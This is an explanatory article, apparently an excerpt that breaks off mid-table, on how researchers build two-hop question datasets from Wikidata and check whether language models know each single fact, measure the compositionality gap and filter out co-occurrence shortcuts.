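# Separating missing knowledge from failed composition in two-hop question datasets

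## What can a wrong answer to a two-hop question mean?

A two-hop question asks for a fact about something that the question describes without naming. To answer "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" from memory, a person recalls that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition", then that his mother's name was Lula. Researchers use such questions to test whether large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, can combine two facts that appeared separately in their training data.

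A model that gives a wrong answer to "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" may lack the fact that Stevie Wonder sang the song or the fact that Lula is his mother, or it may have both and fail to combine them. A right answer is ambiguous too, because if "Superstition" and "Lula" often appeared near each other in the training text, the model could produce "Lula" without using either fact.

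### Terms and notation

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, write a fact as a triple of two entities and the relation between them, such as (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder). They treat the relation as a function, so that singer(Superstition) = Stevie Wonder and mother(Stevie Wonder) = Lula. Substituting the one into the other gives mother(singer(Superstition)) = Lula, or in general form:

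r2(r1(e1)) = e3

The question names the head entity, e1, and asks for the answer entity, e3, without naming the bridge entity, e2 = r1(e1). The inner relation r1 comes first in the reasoning, although it comes last in the English sentence. Because each relation is treated as a function, which returns one value, Yang and colleagues use only facts with a single correct object or one that is the best known.

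A single-hop query asks for one fact on its own. Each two-hop question can be split into two single-hop queries. For example, "The singer of 'Superstition' is" leads from head to bridge, and "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" leads from bridge to answer. When researchers write that a model "knows" a hop, they usually mean only that it completed the single-hop query correctly. Composition is the further step of using the result of the first hop as the input to the second.

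Models can take that step with or without writing it down. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, such as a sentence identifying the singer. In latent reasoning, the model writes no such steps. Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop* uses "latent" for cases where the model must answer immediately, such as naming the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). A chain of thought usually states the bridge entity, so a reader can check it. A latent answer gives only the final name, so the only way to find out which facts the model had is to ask for them separately.

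It also matters whether the model reads the facts in the prompt or recalls them from memory. HotpotQA, a widely used multi-hop dataset, supplies Wikipedia paragraphs with each question. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, consider such datasets unsuitable for studying how a model reasons internally, because they mix recall with reading. Combining recalled facts is much harder than combining facts in the prompt. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three recent models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered questions built from chains of facts, with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, all three models combined up to three facts correctly at least 94 percent of the time. When they had to recall the facts, accuracy at two hops was only 37 to 64 percent, although they had memorized every fact. The questions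 discussed below are mostly of this recall type.

### Building questions from a knowledge graph

Writing thousands of two-hop questions by hand would be slow, so researchers generate them from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. They usually use Wikidata, which is free and public. A two-hop question corresponds to a path of two links.

To build a two-hop query, researchers first find two triples in which the object of one is the subject of the other. Yang and colleagues give the example of (Ubik, author, Philip K. Dick) and (Philip K. Dick, birth city, Chicago). The researchers then fill in sentence templates, which they write by hand for each relation. The template for "author" turns the head entity into a description, "the author of the novel Ubik", and the template for "birth city" has an open slot, "... was born in the city of". Filling the slot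 with the description gives the two-hop query, while filling it with the name "Philip K. Dick" gives the single-hop query for the second fact. The two prompts therefore differ only in how they refer to Philip K. Dick, the bridge entity.

Yang and colleagues used this procedure with 52 combinations of relations to build TwoHopFact, a dataset of 45,595 pairs of prompts. They excluded pairs whose head and bridge entities were identical, since a model could copy the bridge from the question. They also let each bridge entity appear only once among the facts of a given combination, and removed examples from combinations that had far more than the rest.

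In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) first sample bridge entities that have many statements in Wikidata, then attach a fact on either side. This yields 82,020 queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Kim and colleagues use the same construction in five languages and derive five prompts from each pair of triples: the two-hop query, the two single-hop queries, and two incomplete versions of the question used to detect guessing.

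Generating questions this way labels the bridge entity automatically, which makes the single-hop checks easy to create. It can also introduce errors. Yang and colleagues fixed changeable facts as they stood on 1 January 2022. For a prompt about the birth city of South Korea's president, the expected answer is Geoje, where Moon Jae-in was born. Moon left office in May 2022, so a model trained on later text could correctly combine two facts to name his successor's birthplace and still be marked wrong.

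### Four outcomes

With the two single-hop queries and the two-hop query in hand, every question falls into one of four groups.

| | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hops known** | Suggests composition, but a shortcut could give the same answer | Suggests failed composition, but the knowledge may be unstable or the answer key out of date |
| **At least one hop not known** | Suggests a shortcut, or a faulty check of the single hops | Suggests missing knowledge, and leaves open whether the model could combine the facts if it had them |

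*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports counts of both kinds of wrong answer on two-hop questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions with annotated intermediate facts. GPT-J-6B, an older model, gave 298 wrong answers where it got both single hops right and 562 where it got at least one wrong. For Llama 3 8B the counts were 420 and 301. Missing knowledge could therefore account for about 65 percent of GPT-J's errors and 42 percent of Llama's. Llama knew more of the facts and made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of its errors needed another explanation.

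The obvious explanation for a wrong answer is failed composition, and the errors themselves sometimes support it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop chains. The models correctly answered 19 or 20 of the 20 single-hop queries at each hop, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first wording. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Such an answer is good evidence that the model completed only the first hop. However, one of the three models, Qwen3-1.7B, went from 12 to 14 correct when the wording changed, so some of the failures in this small set may be due to phrasing.

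The single-hop check can also overstate what a model knows. *Composition Collapse* (2026), a study of chains of dates and events, notes that a model may answer a sub-question correctly once without having stable access to the fact. If the model then fails to recall the fact in the longer question, the error looks like failed composition but is partly due to unstable knowledge. Unstable knowledge does not explain all such failures, however. The same study found that two post-training methods could differ by less than two percentage points in how stably models knew single facts, but by more than 40 points in how often models failed to combine facts they stably knew.

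A harder problem is that recall may depend on context. Liu and colleagues examined the internal states of their two models on questions where the models answered every hop correctly but got the multi-hop answer wrong. They could decode the later facts less often than in successful cases, and concluded that a model may fail to recall a fact within a multi-hop question even though it gives that fact when asked directly. Whether to call this a failure of recall or of composition is partly a matter of definition. The model has the fact, which rules out missing knowledge in the ordinary sense, but the failure occurs before there is anything to combine. Biran and colleagues, however, could decode the bridge entity from the model's internal state in 41 to 78 percent of their failed cases, depending on the model, so those failures probably occurred at a later step.

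A correct answer from a model that knows both hops is the best evidence of composition, but it is not proof. As Biran and colleagues note, a model could treat "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation and retrieve the answer without recalling the bridge entity.

Systems can often answer a two-hop question correctly while failing one of its sub-questions. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, tested three systems of the time on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and their sub-questions. The systems failed at least one sub-question for 49.8 to 60.4 percent of the two-hop questions they answered correctly. For example, one system correctly answered 1999 when asked in what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. When asked which film that was,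 it answered *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. Tang and colleagues think the systems matched words near "Guns N Roses" in the supplied passages without identifying the film.

Part of the effect came from the scoring. Tang and colleagues first accepted only answers that matched the reference exactly, so "1986 to 2013" counted as wrong where the reference had "from 1986 to 2013". When they also accepted near matches, the share of right answers with a failed sub-question fell to between 38 and 49 percent, going by their counts. Many cases remain, but the drop is large given that the systems themselves did not change. The same scoring problem applies to tests of latent recall, though the percentages do not carry over because these systems read passages instead of answering from memory.

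A similar pattern appears outside two-hop questions. *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes cases where a model answers a harder question correctly but fails a simpler one that the harder one depends on. For example, Llama 3 70B correctly recalled a complex formula but could not apply it. The study attributes part of this to memorization, because the harder questions tended to have textual answers that a model can store whole.

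A wrong answer is least informative about composition when the model doesn't know one of the facts. A model that has never learned who sang "Superstition" would fail the question however good it was at combining facts. It might also fail after learning the name, so we can't tell from the wrong answer whether missing knowledge is the only problem.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a model faces 1,000 two-hop questions and knows both hops for 600 of them. The counts below are made up for illustration.

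| | Two-hop right | Two-hop wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hops known** | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| **At least one hop not known** | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Raw accuracy is 200 out of 1,000, or 20 percent. Accuracy given knowledge is 150 out of 600, or 25 percent, and researchers call the remaining 75 percent the compositionality gap. Of the 800 wrong answers, 450 are candidates for failed composition, and the other 350 involve a fact that the model did not produce when asked directly.

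A model should not be able to combine facts it does not have, so the 50 right answers in the second row suggest either shortcuts or a faulty knowledge check. The estimated composition rate depends considerably on which explanation is correct. If the answers came from shortcuts, the model gets 12.5 percent of questions right without composing anything. At the same rate, shortcuts would also account for 75 of the 150 right answers in the first row, leaving only 75 of the 600 known cases (12.5 percent) as possible composition. If instead the check was too strict and the model knew both facts in all 50 cases, accuracy given knowledge rises to 200 out of 650, or about 31 percent. Both corrections are crude, because shortcuts may work more often for familiar facts, and a check that misclassified 50 right answers would probably have misclassified some wrong ones too.

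Missing knowledge calls for more factual training, while failed composition calls for better reasoning over facts already learned. Researchers studying where composition breaks down inside a model also need failures in which the facts were present. Biran and colleagues therefore kept only the failures in which the model answered both single hops correctly. They found that copying an internal state from a later layer back to an earlier one could produce the correct answer in up to 66 percent of these cases. That figure is an upper bound, because it counts a case as a success if any choice of layers works, but the procedure adds no facts to the model.

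## How do you check that the model knows both facts?

In the invented example, the model knew both facts for 600 of the 1,000 questions. Researchers get such a number by asking the model for each fact separately. How they ask and how they mark the answers affect which questions they keep, and how often the model then seems to fail at composition.

### The single-hop check

For each two-hop question, researchers give the model two single-hop queries, one from the head entity to the bridge entity and one from the bridge entity to the answer. They put the correct bridge entity in the second query so that a mistake on the first hop cannot carry over. If the model answers both queries correctly, they keep the question and look at the model's two-hop answer.

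Yang, Kassner and colleagues describe this procedure in detail in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024). Their dataset, SOCRATES, came after TwoHopFact and has 7,232 two-hop questions. One is about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Nyenrode Business University was founded. A model completed "Nyenrode Business University's inception year is" with "1946", and "In 1946, the Nobel Prize in Literature was awarded to" with "Hermann Hesse". Both answers are correct, so the question passes the check. But when the two-hop query described the year as the university's inception year, the model named Albert Camus, so the case counts as failed composition.

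A program marks the answers. It first normalises the model's output and every accepted name for the entity by converting them to lower case, removing accents and articles, joining the letters of abbreviations, and replacing punctuation with spaces. For SOCRATES, these names come from Wikidata's lists of aliases, so the program accepts "Baile Átha Cliath" as well as "Dublin".

The program accepts an output that contains any of these names as a whole word or phrase. Yang and colleagues call this exact match, even though the output may contain other text. The rule suits models that keep writing after they answer, as the model above did when it described Hesse as a novelist and poet. A model could also pass by listing several candidates, so for SOCRATES the researchers discard cases where the output looks like the options of a multiple-choice question.

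### The compositionality gap and latent composability

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, introduced the best-known measure based on this check. Let K be the number of questions for which a model answers both single-hop queries correctly, and C the number of those for which it also answers the two-hop query correctly. Then:

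compositionality gap = (K − C) / K

The remaining share, C / K, is the accuracy given knowledge from the invented example.

Press and colleagues measured the gap on a dataset called Compositional Celebrities. Each question links a celebrity to a country or a year and then asks for a fact about it, such as the country's calling code or the winner of that year's Masters golf tournament. Yang and colleagues counted 8,693 questions of 17 kinds, and about three quarters of the questions use a country as the link. Press and colleagues chose combinations they thought were unlikely to appear in training text, but a later audit found that most of the answers do appear alongside the celebrity's name. They found that larger GPT-3 models knew more of the single facts but did not have a smaller gap.

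Latent composability is also C / K, but Yang and colleagues first remove guessable and unusable cases, and they require the model to answer without written steps. A case is guessable if the model also answers correctly when given an incomplete version of the question. A case is unusable if the model lists several candidates or states the bridge entity before the answer.

The gap and latent composability add up to 100 percent only when researchers compute them on the same cases. In the invented example, K was 600 and C was 150, so the gap was 75 percent. Suppose that 60 of the 150 right answers are guessable and another 10 are unusable. Removing these 70 cases leaves 80 right answers out of 530, so latent composability is 15 percent and the gap is 85 percent. The original gap of 75 percent covers all 600 cases, so it can't be added to the 15 percent.

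Comparisons between models raise a similar problem, because each model knows different facts. Suppose one model knows 300 easy pairs of facts, and another knows the same 300 plus 300 harder ones. The second model could have lower composability overall even if it did better on the 300 pairs that both know. Yang and colleagues therefore also report comparative latent composability, which uses only questions where every model in the comparison passes both hops and none has a guessable or unusable answer. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes facts that the least knowledgeable model lacks.

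### Checking one hop or both

Some researchers check both facts only when the model gets the two-hop question wrong. Biran and colleagues kept these failures only if the model answered both single-hop questions correctly, but for the successes they used as a comparison, they required only the first to be correct.

There is some reason to treat correct and wrong two-hop answers differently. Researchers have to check both facts after a wrong answer, because it gives no evidence that the model has either. A correct answer shows that the model can at least produce the answer entity, although it may lack the fact linking that entity to the bridge.

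Tang and colleagues' results suggest how often a check of the first hop alone would miss a failure on the second. They tested three passage-reading systems on two-hop questions. When the systems got both the full question and the first sub-question right, they got the second sub-question wrong in 18 to 30 percent of cases, or 13 to 25 percent if near matches count as correct. If only one hop is checked, the first is still the better choice, because the systems missed only the first sub-question more often than only the second.

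We can't calculate the compositionality gap from the sizes of Biran and colleagues' groups, because those sizes show little about how often the model fails. The researchers sampled up to 100 successes and up to 50 failures for each type of bridge entity, to keep the groups balanced and similar in size. The ratio of successes to failures, such as 656 to 595 for Llama 3 70B, therefore reflects the sampling.

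In SOCRATES, a two-hop question counts towards a model's score only if the model answers both single-hop queries correctly, whether or not it then gets the two-hop question right. Yang and colleagues also discard a question if every open model they tested fails one of its single-hop queries. They found that in such cases either the list of accepted answers was faulty or the fact was obscure. This filter doesn't change the open models' composability, because the discarded questions would not have counted for them anyway. It can affect the scores of proprietary models such as GPT-4o, which may have known some of the obscure facts.

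### When the check passes a fact that the model lacks

A model can pass a single-hop query by luck. If it answers "the United States" whenever it hasn't learned a person's country of birth, it will often be right. The name of the head entity can also reveal the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" suggests the United States. Yang and colleagues removed such cases from SOCRATES by asking two other models to guess the country from the name alone and dropping the question if either guessed correctly.

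Overly broad aliases can also cause false passes. The accepted names for the golfer Jack Nicklaus in SOCRATES include "Bear", so the program would accept any output that contains the word "bear".

Even a small share of lucky passes can create an apparent gap. Suppose that 10 percent of the passes on each hop are lucky, independently of the other hop. The model then knows both facts in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the retained cases. A model that composes perfectly would answer these correctly but could fail all the others, so the measured gap could be as high as 19 percent when the true gap is zero. It would be smaller if the model also guessed some of the two-hop answers correctly.

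The 81 percent figure assumes that lucky passes on the two hops are independent. If they always fell on the same questions, the model would know both facts in 90 percent of cases. If they never did, it would know both in 80 percent.

Lucky passes distort the results most for models that compose well. If a model truly knows both facts in 81 percent of cases and never gets a two-hop answer right by luck, a model that composes half the time would appear to do so 40.5 percent of the time, which raises the gap from 50 to 59.5 percent. For a model that composes 10 percent of the time, the gap only rises from 90 to 91.9 percent. A very large gap is therefore unlikely to be mainly due to lucky passes, unless they are much more common than in this example.

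The check should also test each fact in the same direction as the two-hop question, because a model may be able to name a celebrity's mother but not the celebrity when given the mother. The question about the singer of "Superstition" requires the model to identify the singer from the song, so asking which song Stevie Wonder sang would not show that the model can do this.

### When the check fails a fact that the model has

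Missing aliases cause the opposite error. SOCRATES accepts "Hermann Hesse", "Hermann Karl Hesse" and "H. Hesse" but not "Hesse", so a model that answered with just the surname would be marked wrong. It does accept "Einstein" for Albert Einstein.

A model's answer can also depend on the worked examples in the prompt. Gekhman and colleagues asked a model for the capital of Toledo District in Belize several times, changing only the examples that came before the question. The model answered "Punta Gorda", which is correct, under some prompts and "Belmopan" under others. If researchers use a single prompt, whether they count this fact as known depends on which examples they happen to use.

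If false failures were equally likely for all questions, they would shrink the sample without biasing the composition rate. For example, if the check wrongly failed 20 percent of the known facts on each hop, researchers would keep 64 percent of the questions they should have kept.

False failures probably affect some questions more than others. Suppose a model knows both facts for 1,000 questions. For 500 of them, the answers have one common name and the model composes 80 percent of the time. For the other 500, the answers have many names and it composes 20 percent of the time. The true rate is 50 percent. If the check wrongly drops 10 percent of the first group and half of the second, 450 and 250 questions remain. The model composes on 360 of the first group and 50 of the second, or 410 of the remaining 700, so the measured rate rises to about 59 percent.

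Tang and colleagues' counts under their exact and near-match rules show both effects in real data. For each rule, the table gives the share of their 1,000 questions that pass both single-hop checks, and the resulting compositionality gap.

| System | Both hops right, exact match | Both hops right, near match | Gap, exact match | Gap, near match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 27.9% | 40.5% | 17.6% | 10.4% |
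| DecompRC | 34.3% | 51.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| CogQA | 30.3% | 45.4% | 11.9% | 9.9% |

The looser rule increased the number of retained questions by almost half or more for every system. It also lowered each gap, most of all for DFGN. Tang and colleagues applied the same rule to the two-hop answers, so part of that drop comes from accepting more of them.

Using the same alias list to mark the second hop and the two-hop answer reduces the effect of some marking errors. If the list omits "Hesse" and a model writes "Hesse" both times, it fails the second hop, so the question is excluded rather than counted as failed composition. The error inflates the gap only if the model writes "Hermann Hesse" in the single-hop query and "Hesse" in the two-hop query.

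### Degrees of knowing

Asking a question several times is a more reliable check of whether a model knows a fact than asking once. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 each question with ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded 16 answers generated with some randomness and one greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely next piece of text. This gave 170 answers per question.

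They then sorted the facts into four categories. A fact is HighlyKnown if all ten greedy answers are right, MaybeKnown if only some are, and WeaklyKnown if none are but at least one random answer is. It is Unknown if the model never gives the right answer. In a large set of questions built from Wikidata, 24 percent of the facts were HighlyKnown, 23 percent MaybeKnown, 17 percent WeaklyKnown and 36 percent Unknown.

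The threshold greatly affects a two-hop dataset because both facts have to meet it. The last column of the table shows how many pairs would qualify if researchers paired these facts at random.

| A fact counts as known if | Share of facts | Share of pairs with both facts known |
|---|---|---|
| All ten greedy answers are right | 24% | 6% |
| At least one greedy answer is right | 47% | 22% |
| At least one answer of any kind is right | 64% | 41% |

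The two facts in a real pair share a bridge entity, and a model that knows one fact about a famous person probably knows others. The shares in the last column would probably be higher in practice, but the threshold would still matter a lot.

The categories also predict how well the model answers questions after further training. Gekhman and colleagues trained the model further on HighlyKnown facts only and tested it on other questions. It correctly answered 98.7 percent of the HighlyKnown questions, 60.1 percent of the MaybeKnown, 9.0 percent of the WeaklyKnown and 0.6 percent of the Unknown.

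These rates give a rough idea of which facts pass when the model gets one attempt at each question. Applied to the shares above, they imply that only about 60 percent of the right answers concern HighlyKnown facts. If two facts are picked at random from those that pass, the chance that both are HighlyKnown is about 36 percent. Most of the other pairs include a fact that the model recalls only under some prompts, which reflects unstable knowledge rather than lucky guessing.

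One solution is to drop the uncertain facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts when they studied how models forget. A two-hop dataset limited to HighlyKnown facts would give much clearer evidence of failed composition. It would also be much smaller and probably over-represent famous entities, so the result might not apply to facts that the model knows less well.

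Kaplan and colleagues' results also show that a knowledge check can go out of date. They trained a small Qwen model on a mix of known and new facts and tested it on other facts it had reliably known before training. Its accuracy on those other facts peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new ones. Researchers who train a model between the single-hop check and the two-hop test should therefore repeat the check, or they may mistake forgetting for failed composition.

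### Knowledge that the model does not express

Even repeated questions may miss some of what a model has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They collect right and plausible wrong answers to a question, give each a score based on the model, and form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. The model's knowledge for that question is:

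K_q = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

For "Where is the Empire State Building located?", the right answers might be "NYC" and "New York City", and the wrong ones "Chicago", "Boston" and "Paris", which makes six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If "NYC" outscores all three wrong answers but "New York City" outscores only "Boston" and "Paris", the model ranks five of the six pairs correctly and K_q is 0.83. The full definition averages this over different phrasings of the question, and the model knows the fact perfectly only if it ranks every pair correctly under every phrasing.

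Whether a model seems to know a fact depends on how its answers are scored. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing a given answer. For an internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer is correct. If the internal score ranks answers better than any external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

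They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and used another language model to grade them, because text matching can misjudge paraphrases and answers that are more or less specific than the reference. Measured knowledge was on average 40 percent higher with the internal score than with the external ones, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 9 percent of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

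Any check that relies on the model's answers would count those facts as missing. It is less clear whether a two-hop dataset should count them as known. The classifier shows that the model's internal states carry information about which of the supplied candidate answers is right. In a two-hop question, the model has to find the bridge entity without being given candidates, and it may be unable to use knowledge that only a separately trained classifier can extract. A dataset that measures composition can therefore reasonably require the model to produce each fact, although some facts counted as "not known" may be stored in the model in a form it can't use to answer.

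The experiment also leaves open how much phrasing matters. The definition covers every paraphrase of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues used only one phrasing for each because scoring so many answers already took a lot of computation.

### Checking each step of longer chains

Some datasets supply the single-hop questions along with the full question. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides 967 four-hop questions, each split into four sub-questions with answers that human annotators have reviewed. One question asks for a political party in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*. The party must have been founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of three-member committees that seven candidates can form. The answers to the sub-questions are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

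Gu and colleagues grouped the questions by how many sub-questions a model got wrong. When models got all four right, they answered only about 60 percent of the full questions correctly without written reasoning, a compositionality gap of about 40 percent for four hops. Writing out a chain of thought raised accuracy in this group by 21.9 percentage points but made almost no difference when models had missed three sub-questions. Written reasoning thus helped models combine facts they knew but did little to make up for missing ones.

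The 40 percent probably overstates the failure to compose, because the questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model can pass some by guessing. GPT-5.4 answered between 85 and 87 percent of each of the first three sub-questions correctly, and 66 percent of the fourth. If it guesses at random whenever it does not know the answer, about 5 or 6 percent of its correct answers on each of the first three steps are lucky guesses, and 17 percent on the fourth. By the same reasoning as in the 81 percent example, it would know all four answers in only about 70 percent of the cases that pass. This is a rough estimate, since a model may rule out some options, but lucky guesses could account for a good part of the gap.

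The last sub-question is also harder to interpret than a normal single-hop query. To find the Irish party that dates from 35 years before 1968, a model has to subtract and then recall which party began in 1933. A model that fails may know when Fine Gael began but be unable to combine that fact with the arithmetic. Gu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on the fourth step to the difficulty of combining several facts. But each sub-question already includes the correct answers to the earlier ones, so at least part of the difficulty must come from the last sub-question itself.

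Multiple choice also tests whether a model can recognise an answer, while latent composition requires it to recall the bridge entity unaided. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much models depend on seeing the answer by replacing the correct option in science questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply for all six models, whereas adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option had little effect. A model that picks the right option may therefore be unable to reject the wrong ones from its own knowledge, so an open question is a safer single-hop check.

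Wang and colleagues also looked for internal signs that a task relies more on knowledge or on reasoning. Across 24 benchmarks, they measured how widely a model spreads its attention over the input and how much of its internal state is close to zero. In the early layers, differences in the share of near-zero values depended partly on how the input ended. When they added the same ending to every question, the new ranking of the benchmarks matched the old one only weakly, with a correlation of 0.37. With or without the shared ending, there was no statistically significant difference between benchmarks that mainly need knowledge and those that mainly need reasoning. Wang and colleagues do not present the method as a direct measure of either. Because it describes whole benchmarks, it cannot show whether a model knows the two facts behind a particular question, so researchers still need the single-hop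 queries.

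## Could the model have seen the answer next to the name?

A model that passes both single-hop checks can still answer a two-hop question without combining the two facts. It may use the subject-object shortcut, producing the answer because it often appeared near the head entity in training text, as "Lula" might have appeared near "Superstition". To limit this, researchers search large text collections for documents that mention both names and drop the question if they find any.

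### Does co-occurrence affect single facts?

This search is worthwhile only if models choose answers by how often names appear together. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tested this on single facts in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. They studied 32 BERT-type models, an older design that fills in a blanked-out word. They had the models' training text, which came from Wikipedia and a collection of books, so they could count how often any two names appeared in the same sentence.

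A high co-occurrence count doesn't show that a model relies on co-occurrence to answer. "Paris" appears with "France" far more often than with "Germany", but a model that had learned geography would also link Paris to France. Elazar and colleagues therefore added prompts that keep the names but change the meaning, such as "Paris is not the capital of". A model that still completes the prompt with "France" is probably relying on the names rather than the whole sentence.

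They then compared the object that appears most often with each subject to the next most common one. Let T be 1 for the most common object and 0 for the other. Let Y be 1 if the model predicts the object in question, and let c be the range that its count falls in, such as 101 to 1,000 sentences. The effect of being the most common object is then:

effect = Σ_c P(c) × [P(Y = 1 | T = 1, c) − P(Y = 1 | T = 0, c)]

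Using ranges limits the comparison to objects with similar counts. For example, "Safari" appears in 269 sentences with "Apple" and 256 with "Google", so both counts fall in the same range.

The effect was 18.5 percentage points for BERT-base and 19.8 for BERT-large. A simulated model that always chose the most common object scored 100, and one that always gave the correct fact scored close to zero. The effect differed between relations. Across 25 versions of BERT-base, it averaged almost 58 points for manufacturers and for capitals, but about 2 for places of birth.

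These estimates depend on Elazar and colleagues having measured everything that influences both the counts and the predictions, an assumption they describe as untestable. The effect also depends on the model. It was only 5.8 points for a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that they trained on the same text.

In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) found a similar bias in large language models, which tended to rank words that often appear with the subject above the correct answer. Their project page gives the example of a hypothetical model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears with "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does. The models also had trouble recalling facts whose subject and object rarely appear together, even after further training on those facts. Training designed to reduce the bias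 helped the models memorize the rare facts they trained on but did little for other rare facts.

The bias can therefore lead to wrong answers as well as right ones. In a two-hop test, it inflates the score only when the name that appears most often with the head entity is the correct answer.

### Shortcuts in multi-hop questions

*Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in 3,000 MQuAKE questions with two to four hops by searching Wikipedia for text that mentions both the head entity and the final answer. More than two thirds of the questions had at least one match, and some had over 10,000. "Twitter" and "United States of America" appear together 35,435 times, so a model could give the citizenship of Twitter's CEO without identifying the CEO. "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump" never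 appear together, so a model that names Trump as the head of state of Rivers's country probably didn't learn the link directly.

To see whether models use these links, Ju and colleagues used knowledge editing, which alters a model's parameters to replace one fact with another. Suppose a model has learned that Japan will host the next Olympics, and researchers change the host to France. If asked which continent will host the Games, a model that combines the new host with its continent should answer Europe, while a model that links the Olympics directly to Asia should still answer Asia. Ju and colleagues counted a shortcut failure whenever a model got every single-hop question right after the edit but gave the old answer to the multi-hop question.

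They tested GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with three editing methods and asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. Depending on the model and method, 15 to 24 percent of the edited cases had at least one shortcut failure. In the cases that failed in all three wordings, the head and answer entities also tended to appear together more often.

However, the model could also give the old answer without using a shortcut. Liu and colleagues found that recall can depend on context, so an edit might change the model's answer to the direct question but not the fact it recalls in the longer one. The model would then be combining facts correctly, but one of them would be outdated.

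Ju and colleagues also identified the neurons, or internal units, that contributed most to the original multi-hop answers. Switching them off reduced the share of cases with a shortcut failure by 0.5 to 10 percentage points. But the share with a correct answer changed by less than 3 points, and in one case it fell. The result is also hard to interpret, because switching off neurons that support the original answer should make the model give that answer less often, whether it found the answer by shortcut or by composition.

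Comparing the neurons involved in single-hop and multi-hop questions also gives only weak evidence. A model that composes should use some of the same neurons for both. In GPT-J, the overlap was 2.9 percent for questions whose head and answer appear together more than ten times, and 3.4 percent for the rest. The lower overlap in the first group fits the shortcut explanation, but both overlaps are too small to show much about how the model found its answers.

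### How SOCRATES filters out shared pages

Yang and colleagues designed SOCRATES to exclude questions that a model could answer with this shortcut. They began by choosing facts that are probably well known on their own but rarely mentioned together. Birth years work well as bridge entities because many people share each one, and a text about a person seldom mentions who won a Nobel Prize in that person's birth year. Chains that go from a novel to its main character to the character's creator work badly because a text about the novel will usually name its author.

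SOCRATES also excludes questions whose answer is connected to the head entity in some other way. For example, the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, but she was also born there, so a model could get the right answer from her birthplace alone. The dataset therefore leaves out questions where the host country is also the person's country of birth or citizenship. It also leaves out questions about who won a prize in the year a university was founded if the winner has a degree from that university.

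This left about 100,000 candidate questions. Most developers don't publish their training data, so Yang and colleagues searched a proxy corpus of public training text instead. They combined six collections containing about 4.8 billion different documents, mostly from Dolma, the data used to train the OLMo family of open models. They dropped a question if any alias of the head entity appeared in the same document as any alias of the answer.

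The search removed roughly two thirds of the candidates and left about 32,000 questions. Questions with a year as the bridge entity far outnumbered the others, and Yang and colleagues kept only a sample of them, which reduced the dataset to 7,232 questions. Of these, 6,975 (96 percent) still have a year as the bridge entity, and only 166 have a country.

Although the head and answer entities must never share a document, Yang and colleagues kept a question only if the head and bridge entities appeared together at least once in Dolma, and the bridge and answer entities did too. A model trained on similar text would therefore have had some chance to learn each fact separately. The filtering may still favour obscure entities, since names that appear in few documents are less likely to share one.

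### Auditing an earlier dataset

Yang and colleagues also tested Press and colleagues' dataset, Compositional Celebrities, by searching Dolma for the celebrity and the answer in each question. They found both in the same document at least once for 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3 percent), which leaves 1,278 with no match. The total of 1,728 in their table is a misprint, since the rows add up to 1,278.

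The share varies widely with the kind of answer:

| What the question asks for | Questions with a match | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the celebrity's country | 468 of 468 | 100% |
| Country's latitude, rounded | 468 of 468 | 100% |
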